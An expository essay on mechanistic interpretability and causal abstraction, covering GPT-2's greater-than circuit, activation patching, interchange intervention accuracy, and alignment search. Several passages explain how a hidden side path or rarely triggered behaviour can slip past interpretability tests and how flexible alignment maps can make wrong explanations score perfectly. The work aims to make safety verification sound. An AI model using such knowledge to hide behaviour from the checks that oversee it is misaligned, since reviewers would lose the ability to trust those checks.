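# Choosing the Level of Detail in Neural Network Interpretability, and What Coarse Explanations Miss

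## The levels at which a network can be described

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Training sets a network's parameters automatically, so nobody designs the resulting procedure, and in most cases nobody understands it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decision-making understood when knowing its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

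People can describe the same network at many levels of detail, from single numbers in memory to a sentence of plain English. The level of detail, or grain, of a description depends on what it counts as one unit and which differences it ignores. Any description coarser than the full list of numbers omits something. This omission is usually what makes the description useful, since a list of numbers explains nothing to most readers. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the description to argue that a model is safe, because the description may omit the part that misbehaves.

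### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 120 million parameters (the numbers set during training). Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it assigns most of the probability to two-digit endings above 32. Explaining why requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes its output.

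The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so here it only has to supply the last two digits of the end year. Each token enters as a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, that encodes which token it is and where it stands. The vector then passes through 12 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions in layer *l*, at token position *t*, roughly as follows:

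$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x^{(l,t)};\, x^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Each block adds its output to the running vector, so the vector always equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

The sum in the top equation runs over attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. Heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. A head computes a score for the current position and each one before it. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of vectors it computes from those positions. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends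 to that token.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each of the 3,072 results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 values in the middle are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and another softmax converts them to probabilities.

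### One prediction, explained at several levels

The most detailed answer to the question about the war is that multiplying and adding these stored numbers in this order, with rounding at each step, puts most of the probability above 32. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, remark that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But these facts don't help anyone see the principle at work.

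In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien looked for better answers. They scored the model by its total probability on years after the start year minus its total on all the other two-digit years. This probability difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts of this form, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

At the level of individual neurons, Hanna and colleagues tested how each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 (they number layers from 0) directly affects the logits, and found that most had almost no direct effect. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because each contributes a fixed pattern of increases and decreases over the candidate years, which its activation only scales, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons compute greater-than imperfectly, and adding more neurons improves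 the result.

The description is shorter at the level of components, which are parts of the architecture such as heads and MLPs. A few heads in the middle and later layers attend from the end of the prompt back to the "32" and carry the start year to the final position. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years. MLP 11 does much the same, but only for roughly the first 50 years after the start year.

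Many researchers prefer to work with features, which are variables that the network seems to represent, usually as directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons). They do so because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. One theory, superposition, attributes this to networks storing more features than they have dimensions. Dunefsky and colleagues train a wider, sparser stand-in for an MLP and read features from it. One such feature in GPT-2 small responds most strongly to fragments like "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", so it appears to track Polish surnames. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a feature-level result about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A description in terms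 of heads and MLPs has no unit for the intermediate step, Texas.

Features need testing, though. Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors entering MLP 8 in two dimensions and found that they line up in order of start year. Those dimensions seem to hold the variable the circuit uses, but removing them changed the model's performance very little. The probability difference was still 64.7% even after they removed from the heads' output all the start-year information that a linear method can extract.

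A circuit is a subgraph of connected components or features that researchers think produces one behaviour. The year circuit contains seven heads and four MLPs, out of 156 heads and MLPs in the model. The connections show how each component affects the output, which a list of components would not. Disrupting MLP 8's direct route to the logits cut performance by 14%, while disrupting its route through the later MLPs cut it by 39%. For MLP 10, the drops were 56% and 16%. So MLP 8 affects the output mostly through later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects it directly.

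The coarsest description is an algorithm in words, such as "find the start year, then favour every later year". That is a fair summary, but it is very easy to over-read, and anyone who concluded from it that GPT-2 "can compare numbers" would make bad predictions. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" (YY standing for any two digits), GPT-2 should favour earlier years, but it favours later ones because the same circuit activates. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where later years would be right, it relies on other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues also could not rule out that the circuit works as a lookup table, with the MLPs having memorised which years exceed which.

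### Activation patching

Finding that a head carries the start year does not show that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers interfere with the computation. Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

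1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the patched run, that component carried something that tells the two landmarks apart. A common measure is the gap between two logits, *L* = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), on a scale set by the other two runs:

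$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zero means that the patch did nothing, and one means that it restored the clean behaviour completely.

Researchers can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two swaps test different things. Restoring a clean value tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted value tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

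Their illustration uses three components, where C reads from A and B and produces the output. Suppose C needs both. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the output, since B is still corrupted, while corrupting A in a clean run breaks it. Now suppose either one is enough. Restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone has no effect because C can still use B. Restoring components one at a time therefore misses A and B when C needs both, and corrupting them one at a time misses them when C needs only one. Real transformers contain such redundancy. When a researcher disables the heads that normally perform a function, some other heads take over.

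Results also depend on the pair of prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the answer a country, because both prompts call for one. Some researchers skip the second prompt and overwrite the activation with zero or an average. Removing a component's contribution in any of these ways is called ablation.

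The year circuit passed both kinds of test. For corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which should push the model towards years that are too early. When they fed corrupted input to everything outside the circuit, the probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When they corrupted only the circuit, it fell to −36.6%. With everything outside the circuit corrupted, the cutoff between wrong and right years was sharper than in the whole model (8% against 6%, comparing the years just after and just before the start year), so the rest of the model was apparently blurring the cutoff slightly.

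Such a swap is also called an interchange intervention. Researchers can also use it to test a simpler model of the network, by making the matching swap in that model and comparing the outputs.

### Three senses of "coarse"

An explanation can be coarse because it uses bigger units, keeps fewer of them, or records their values less exactly. Geiger and colleagues define each of these as a formal operation and prove that, in their framework, any mapping from a detailed model to a simpler one can be built from these three operations.

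Merging smaller units produces larger ones. Treating MLP 10 as a single unit, for example, merges its 3,072 neurons. The merged unit still contains all 3,072 values, but the description no longer shows which neuron did what.

Some descriptions leave out units, as the year circuit leaves out 145 of 156 heads and MLPs. When the formal operation drops a unit, it moves that unit's influence into the links between its neighbours. A circuit diagram discards that influence and treats the missing parts as if they made no difference to the behaviour.

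A description becomes less exact when it treats different values as the same. Saying that a head's output "means 32" ignores every variation in its 768 numbers that doesn't change that meaning. Storing those numbers with fewer digits is a simpler case. Ignoring such differences can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. But ignoring differences can also ruin an explanation. Suppose X is either 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. If the description records both values of X as "True", it can no longer determine Y.

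A description can be fine in one of these respects and coarse in another. The ten-neuron account of MLP 10 uses small units, single neurons, but omits 3,062 of them. An account that tracks the exact output of every layer omits nothing at that level, though its units are whole layers.

### Marr's three levels

An older scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr, sorts descriptions by the question they answer. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cash register. At the level of the task, which Marr called computational, the register adds. At the level of the algorithm, it represents numbers in decimal, starts with the least significant digits and carries. At the level of implementation, it is made of gears or silicon. For a language model, a task-level description could be "it completes sentences grammatically",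 an algorithm-level description "it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular, and picks the verb to match", and an implementation-level description "these neurons encode the subject's number".

Knowing what task a network performs does not tell us which algorithm it uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A person might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect.

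Marr's levels are a poor measure of how detailed a description is, however, and the literature disagrees about where circuits belong. *Understanding Large Language Models* places the study of neurons at the implementation level and circuits at the algorithmic level, while He and colleagues describe circuit studies as implementation work. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) says that mechanistic interpretability as a whole is strongest at the implementation level, and that prompting a model and observing its behavior is strongest at the level of the task. The disagreement is understandable because a circuit description identifies both physical parts and what they compute. Marr's levels are more useful for identifying what kind of claim someone is making. On deception, for instance, He and colleagues separate what would count as lying for an AI system, how a model represents the truth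 and an intention to deceive, and which of its parts do this.

### Which unit to choose

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys interpretability research according to the unit of analysis used. It calls these units "mediators", a term from causal inference for anything on the causal path between input and output, and every type it considers has a drawback.

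| Unit | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | There are few, so even slow methods can cover them all | Mixes many features and roles; interventions have side effects |
| Neuron | Small, and easy to test one by one | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | Can capture what neurons encode jointly | 2ⁿ possible sets among *n* neurons; concepts may still not line up with them |
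| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons; captures relations between tokens | Usually has several roles; other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Subspace (several directions together) | Can capture a variable spread over many neurons | Finding it takes a prior hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computing |
| Single direction | Often matches one concept; allows fine control | Infinitely many candidates; the search adds learned parameters, which can mislead |

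The level that Mueller and colleagues recommend depends on the goal. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour but has no theory of it should start with directions that an algorithm finds unaided. Subspaces are better for testing a specific hypothesis, and heads, neurons or whole layers may be enough if the aim is only to locate a behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also doubt that this list is complete, because some features are not single directions. For example, models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

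Sharkey and colleagues argue that the units that come with the architecture do not carve a network "at its joints", because neurons and heads have mixed roles and some representations seem to span several layers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels next to it. If one neuron looks important, for example, a researcher would check whether the surrounding population still carries the computation without it. They also warn that showing that a part matters does not show what it does, which applies to all patching results.

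This attitude seems right, especially where safety is at stake. Suppose a developer says that a model will not deceive its users and offers a circuit as evidence. The circuit might combine the part that matters with others, leave it out, or treat two values as equal when they lead to different behaviour. GPT-2's year circuit did well in both directions of patching but still gave wrong answers when "started" and "ended" were swapped. Every explanation omits something. To judge when an omission undermines the claim that a model is safe, we first need to define what it means for a simpler model to be true of a network.

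## Causal abstraction: when a simpler model is true of a network

A simpler model can give the same answers as a network without describing how the network works. For example, a table of prompts and a chatbot's replies would match the chatbot on those prompts without explaining how it produced the replies. Causal abstraction sets a stricter test, in which the simpler model must still match the network after a researcher changes an internal value in one and makes the corresponding change in the other.

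Suppose a small network has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each a whole number from 0 to 3. Someone proposes that it computes the sum *S* = *a* + *b*, then answers "yes" if *S* + *c* is at least 5 and "no" otherwise. The network does this, except that a side path reads the inputs directly and flips the answer to "no" when all three are 3. Whether the proposal is true of the network depends on how we define "true".

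### The consistency condition

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. The proposal above has five variables: the three inputs, *S* and the answer. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms are the multiplications and nonlinear functions that produce them. Running a model on an input yields a total setting, which is one value for every variable.

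A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and everything downstream of the variable runs as usual. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0 and 1, and a researcher sets *S* to 6. The proposed model now outputs "yes", because 6 + 1 is at least 5, even though *a* + *b* is still 0. Activation patching is a hard intervention on a network, with the constant taken from another run.

Comparing the two models takes two maps. The first, τ, translates a total setting of the network into a total setting of the simpler model, for instance by reading a pattern of activations as "*S* is 4". The second, ω, translates interventions, so that "overwrite these neurons with that pattern" becomes "set *S* to 4". With *L* for the low-level model (the network) and *H* for the high-level one (the explanation), the consistency condition is:

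$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big) \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in the set } I$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, then runs the simpler model with it. Both must produce the same setting.

How strict the condition is depends on the set *I*. If *I* contains only choices of input, and the simpler model has no variables besides input and output, the condition requires only that the simpler model give the right answers, so the table of prompts and replies would meet it.

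### Exact, constructive and approximate abstraction

When the condition holds, the simpler model is an exact transformation of the network. The condition can be weak when a model has random inputs, because it then compares probability distributions, and two distributions can match by coincidence. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe two unrelated models that are each an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which the high-level model loses the causal link between two of its variables and still satisfies the condition.

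To rule out a match that holds only by coincidence under one distribution, Beckers and Halpern require a uniform transformation. For every distribution over the low-level model's inputs, there must be some distribution over the high-level model's inputs that makes the two models match. Another remedy is to enlarge the set of interventions. A "strong" abstraction must cover every hard intervention on the high-level model.

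Randomness matters less for neural networks because the same input and weights give the same activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore leave out probability and compare single runs, but the choice of interventions still matters just as much.

Constructive abstraction restricts the map itself. The researcher sorts the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable of the simpler model, plus a leftover group that matches none of them. For each variable of the simpler model, a separate function computes the value from the activations in the matching group. This fits the everyday idea that *S* is "in" particular neurons. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates a conjecture by Beckers and Halpern that strong abstractions are always constructive.

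Geiger and colleagues give an example that fully meets the condition. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. The obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four hidden neurons hold the result for the first pair and four others hold the result for the second. The remaining hidden neurons go in the leftover group. There are three possible shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. The condition holds for all 81, for all 6,561 combinations of an input with a value borrowed from another input, and for all 531,441 combinations with two borrowed values.

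Nobody sets the weights of a language model by hand, and explanations of trained networks rarely fit this well. The practical question is how far an explanation is from fitting. The error for a single intervention is the distance *d* between the ends of the two routes:

$$e(i) = d\Big(\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big),\ \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big)$$

A researcher can then summarise the errors by their average, over some probability distribution *P* of interventions, or by the largest one:

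$$E_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\,[\,e(i)\,] \qquad\qquad E_{\text{max}} = \max_{i \in I}\, e(i)$$

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call a model an approximate abstraction at level α if its largest error is at most α. They leave the choice of distance to the application. Geiger and colleagues allow any summary statistic and use the average in their examples. One example amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two agree when there is nothing to carry and differ by 10 when there is, which happens for 45% of digit pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5, although each individual error is either 0 or 10.

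### Interchange interventions, step by step

The usual way to test an explanation of a network is with interchange interventions. Each one uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is (0, 1, 2) and the source is (3, 2, 0):

1. Run the simpler model on the source and record *S*, which is 3 + 2 = 5.
2. Run the simpler model on the base, but set *S* to 5. It computes 5 + 2 = 7 and answers "yes". Without the swap it would have computed 3 and answered "no".
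3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly hold *S*.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and read its answer.
5. Check whether the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which they agree. It equals one minus the average error above if *d* is 0 when the final answers match and 1 otherwise.

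This procedure doesn't require knowing beforehand which activation pattern means "5", because the source input supplies the label. The pattern at that place when the network runs on (3, 2, 0) stands for 5. If two inputs produce the same pattern there but have different values of *S*, that pattern gets two conflicting labels and the abstraction fails.

IIA can detect a wrong explanation of a network that passes every ordinary test. Suppose a different network has no side path, and computes *b* + *c* first and then adds *a*. It answers all 64 inputs correctly, but a researcher mistakes the place that holds *b* + *c* for the place that holds *S*. After a swap, the network adds the base's *a* to the source's *b* and *c*, while the simpler model adds the base's *c* to the source's *a* and *b*. Their answers agree on 2,512 of the 4,096 pairs, so IIA is 61.3%. It is this high because yes-or-no answers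 often match by luck, even when the explanation has the wrong variable. The Stanford AI Lab points to the same pattern in trained models, which can have perfect accuracy on the task but imperfect IIA.

### A wrong explanation with an IIA of 98.4%

The network with the side path has 64 possible inputs and therefore 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of base and source.

If the base is not (3, 3, 3), the side path stays inactive, so the patched network adds the source's *S* to the base's *c* and compares the result with 5, just as the simpler model does. This is true even when the *source* is (3, 3, 3), because the researcher copies only the sum, 6, and the side path reads the base's inputs. All 63 × 64 = 4,032 of these pairs match.

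If the base is (3, 3, 3), the side path flips the answer whatever the source is, so all 64 of these pairs fail. IIA is 4,032 / 4,096, or 98.4%.

On the input (3, 3, 3), the simpler model computes 9 and answers "yes", while the network answers "no". The average error is 1/64, about 0.016, but the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible. Most people would accept an explanation with that average error, but it omits the only thing a safety reviewer needed to know if the network's "no" is the dangerous answer.

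Interchange interventions didn't help here, either. Comparing the answers on all 64 inputs also gives 98.4%, and shows directly which input is the odd one out. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers have to sample. In this example, thirty random pairs would miss the side path 62% of the time, and it would take 191 pairs to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

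The score also depends on which bases the researcher includes:

| Bases tested | Pairs | Failures | IIA | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 inputs | 4,096 | 64 | 98.4% | 1 |
| All except (3, 3, 3) | 4,032 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Only (3, 3, 3) | 64 | 64 | 0% | 1 |

The network and the explanation are the same in every row. The explanation exactly describes what swapping *S* does on 63 of the 64 inputs, and it is always wrong on the remaining input. An abstraction holds relative to a set of inputs and a set of interventions, so a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless both are specified.

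*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) builds this dependence into the definition of an abstraction. Each abstraction comes with a context, which lists the permitted interventions and the permitted environments (probability distributions over the outside influences on each model). An exact transformation needs to hold in one environment, while a uniform transformation needs to hold in all of them. Felekis and colleagues choose a requirement between these two by learning a map that minimises the error, averaged over interventions, in the worst environment within a chosen distance of the observed data.

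This seems the right kind of compromise for a system that will receive somewhat different inputs after release. It could still miss the side path, because the guarantee covers only environments within the chosen distance, and an average over interventions can hide a rare failure. The method also assumes models with additive noise and a linear map between them, a setup very different from a language model.

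### Searching for the variable

So far the researcher has known where to look for *S*, but in a trained network the variable could be in any layer, spread over any number of neurons, and there are too many possible sets of neurons to check them all. Early work narrowed the search with heuristics, such as training a small classifier to see where a value could be read off. The alternative is to train the network to pass the interchange tests for a chosen algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab recommends this when the developer controls training, but this method doesn't explain a network that already exists.

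Even a complete search over neurons could fail, because a variable may not line up with neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two bits stored in two neurons along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so that each neuron depends on both bits. If both bits are 0 in the base and only the first is 1 in the source, copying the first neuron from source to base and then undoing the tilt gives 0.88 for the first bit, which should be 1, and 0.32 for the second, which should stay at 0. Rotating by 20 degrees in the other direction before the swap makes each coordinate hold one bit, so the swap gives the correct values.

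Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such a rotation. Call the activation vector *h* and the rotation matrix *R*. In the rotated coordinates *Rh*, the method reserves a few coordinates for *S* and swaps only those:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big(\,M R\, h_{\text{source}} + (\mathbb{1} - M)\, R\, h_{\text{base}}\,\big)$$

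Here *M* is a matrix that keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the rest to zero, 𝟙 is the identity matrix, and *R*ᵀ rotates the result back. For each pair of inputs, the simpler model supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts *R*, but not the network's weights, so that the network gives those answers as often as possible. Coordinates that belong to no variable form a remainder, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activity that does not affect the behaviour.

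In DAS, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates *S* gets, usually by trying several numbers. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and swaps the coordinate in proportion to that weight.

The method works on small networks whose weights are uninformative on inspection. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on the shape-pair task, a learned rotation makes the obvious algorithm a constructive abstraction. The original work on DAS found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between items and entailment between words (as "poodle" entails "dog"). The representation of entailment could be broken down further into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality could not. Someone who stopped at the perfect score for entailment would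 have missed this finer structure.

A high IIA after such a search is weaker evidence than a high IIA at a place chosen beforehand, because gradient descent optimized the rotation for that score. Restricting the search to rotations at least limits what it can fit, whereas more flexible alignment maps can make almost any explanation fit almost any network.

### Starting without a hypothesis

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first guesses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Guessing is difficult when nobody knows how the task could be done. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) give the example of a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, they try to learn the simpler model from the activations alone.

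They assume that many neurons share the same causes and effects, so that influence passes through a small number of hidden factors. They prove that if the network has this structure, the model made of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the network. To recover the factors, they also need each one to have "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds into that factor and no other, and at least one neuron that it alone drives. The connections are then unique apart from the order of the factors. The factors' values can be recovered only up to a change of scale, and only if some of the mechanisms are linear.

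On simulated systems that satisfy these assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones where theory allows a linear match. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and fitted three factors to the 96 hidden neurons of each. The obvious method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3, and one factor did correlate with divisibility by 2, at 0.80. On a measure that also picks up nonlinear relations, the match with the expected concepts averaged 0.72, against 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32. The method may have missed it, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only up to a million. Saulus and colleagues can't tell from this experiment which is true. They also had to fix the number of factors in advance, and have not yet tested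 whether intervening on a learned factor changes the network's answers as predicted.

### Testing the tests

IIA is one of many scores for explanations, and a researcher can check a score only on systems where the right explanation is already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas of simulated particles explained by the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor described at several levels, and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote the alignment map by hand and made deliberately broken versions of the explanation. They then tested more than thirty metrics. After rescaling, each metric should give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15.

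Metrics based on interventions were best at separating the two. Scores based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs, or the information in a representation were less reliable, and many could not handle all the systems.

Méloux and colleagues also propose a metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which is an average error of the kind defined above. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the final answer, and it changes the leftover group. An explanation that ignores some variables implies that changing them has no effect, so CAE overwrites them with random values and counts any change in the result as an error.

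In each of six controlled experiments, Méloux and colleagues compared a valid explanation with a broken one that looks the same until someone intervenes. They ran every metric 100 times on both versions and checked whether the scores differed significantly.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the leftover group | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
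| It omits a backup path that is normally silent | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong (3*x* for 2*x*), and a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It routes an effect through a variable that plays no part in it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It is wrong about an intermediate value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It omits a real intermediate step and links input to output directly | Missed | Caught | Caught |

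The wrong intermediate value is arguably a change of units, and it counts as an error only because the benchmark fixes in advance which activation stands for which number. Two of the results for IIA are also puzzling. As defined above, IIA installs only values that some input produces, so it should miss the error about a value that no input produces. It should catch the omitted intermediate step, because swapping that variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. The exact tally probably depends on how the benchmark implements IIA. The failures on omitted variables are expected from the definition, and they matter most for safety.

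The silent backup path closely resembles the side path in the network with three inputs. Suppose the side path has an internal flag that switches on at (3, 3, 3). The proposed explanation leaves the flag out, so full CAE would set it at random, and the answer would flip about half the time on any input. A few interventions would reveal the side path, which takes 191 random pairs to find with IIA. However, the test shows only that the flag *can* change the answer, not that any real input switches it on. In a large network, random noise may also never resemble the one pattern that activates a hidden path. In the experiment with the unreachable value, disturbing the leftover variables also raised the error of the valid explanation, which made the broken one harder to identify.

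For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a valid one, but that figure applies to errors that show up often. To study rare errors, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ, and 95% detection took roughly 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, an error that affects a fraction *p* of inputs takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions to find, whatever the network's depth or width. A behaviour that one prompt in a million triggers would therefore take about three million random trials to find with 95% confidence.

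Méloux and colleagues also prove that when descriptions are stacked, their errors at most add up. If neurons map to features with an average error of 0.02, and features map to an algorithm with an average error of 0.03, then the combined map from neurons to algorithm has an error of at most 0.05. This holds when the interventions at the different levels match up and *d* is the total variation distance between distributions. Researchers can therefore check a coarse explanation in stages.

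It is unclear how far the benchmark's results apply to language models. Only two of the ten systems, a logic circuit and the gene network, have any leftover variables, so only those two and the controlled experiments support disturbing them. The only transformer among the ten was compiled rather than trained. Every system also came with a sensible, handwritten alignment map. CAE scores a network, an explanation and a map together, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone from making the map complicated enough for the explanation to pass.

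## How a wrong explanation can pass the causal tests

Every test in the previous section relies on an alignment map from the network's activations to the variables of the simpler model. If the map is complicated enough, it can do the computation that the explanation credits to the network. Simple maps are safer, but they can still connect parts of a network that don't normally work together. Even when an explanation passes every test perfectly, other explanations that are incompatible with it may pass too.

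### Maps that do the network's work

In distributed alignment search (DAS), any reversible function φ can take the place of the rotation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\,M\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}}) + (\mathbb{1} - M)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\,\big)$$

As before, *M* selects the coordinates to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, some choice of φ gives any algorithm an IIA of 100% on any network, provided that:

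1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answer on every input.

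Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if its activations are real numbers with no rounding. The third can fail because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.

The proof turns the map φ into a lookup table. In the earlier example, the proposed explanation is that a network computes *S* = *a* + *b* and answers "yes" if *S* + *c* is at least 5. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, φ can set every coordinate to a code number that identifies the whole input. The researcher then says that one of these coordinates holds *S*. In a sense it does, because anyone who knows the input can calculate *a* + *b*.

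Swapping that coordinate, with (0, 1, 2) as the base and (3, 2, 0) as the source, gives a mixture of two codes. No normal run produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can translate it into any activations. The simpler model computes 5 + 2 = 7 and answers "yes". Whoever builds the map does this addition in advance and has φ⁻¹ translate the mixture into activations that make the network answer "yes", so the network itself never adds 5 and 2. There are always enough such activations to give each mixture its own, because the mixtures are countable and each answer has uncountably many activation vectors that lead to it, since a small enough change to a vector doesn't change the answer.

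The same trick would hide most of the evidence for the side path in the earlier example, which flips the answer on (3, 3, 3). With an ordinary map, all 64 pairs with (3, 3, 3) as the base failed. Suppose φ covers a whole layer, including the signal from the side path, and the layer distinguishes all 64 inputs. Then 63 of those pairs become mixtures that φ⁻¹ can translate arbitrarily. The only remaining failure is (3, 3, 3) paired with itself, and IIA rises from 98.4% to 99.98%.

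### Perfect scores on random networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it. To test whether it would, Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with the linear maps of ordinary DAS.

One task was hierarchical equality, a version of the shape-pair task that uses lists of four numbers instead of shapes. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher could take as evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

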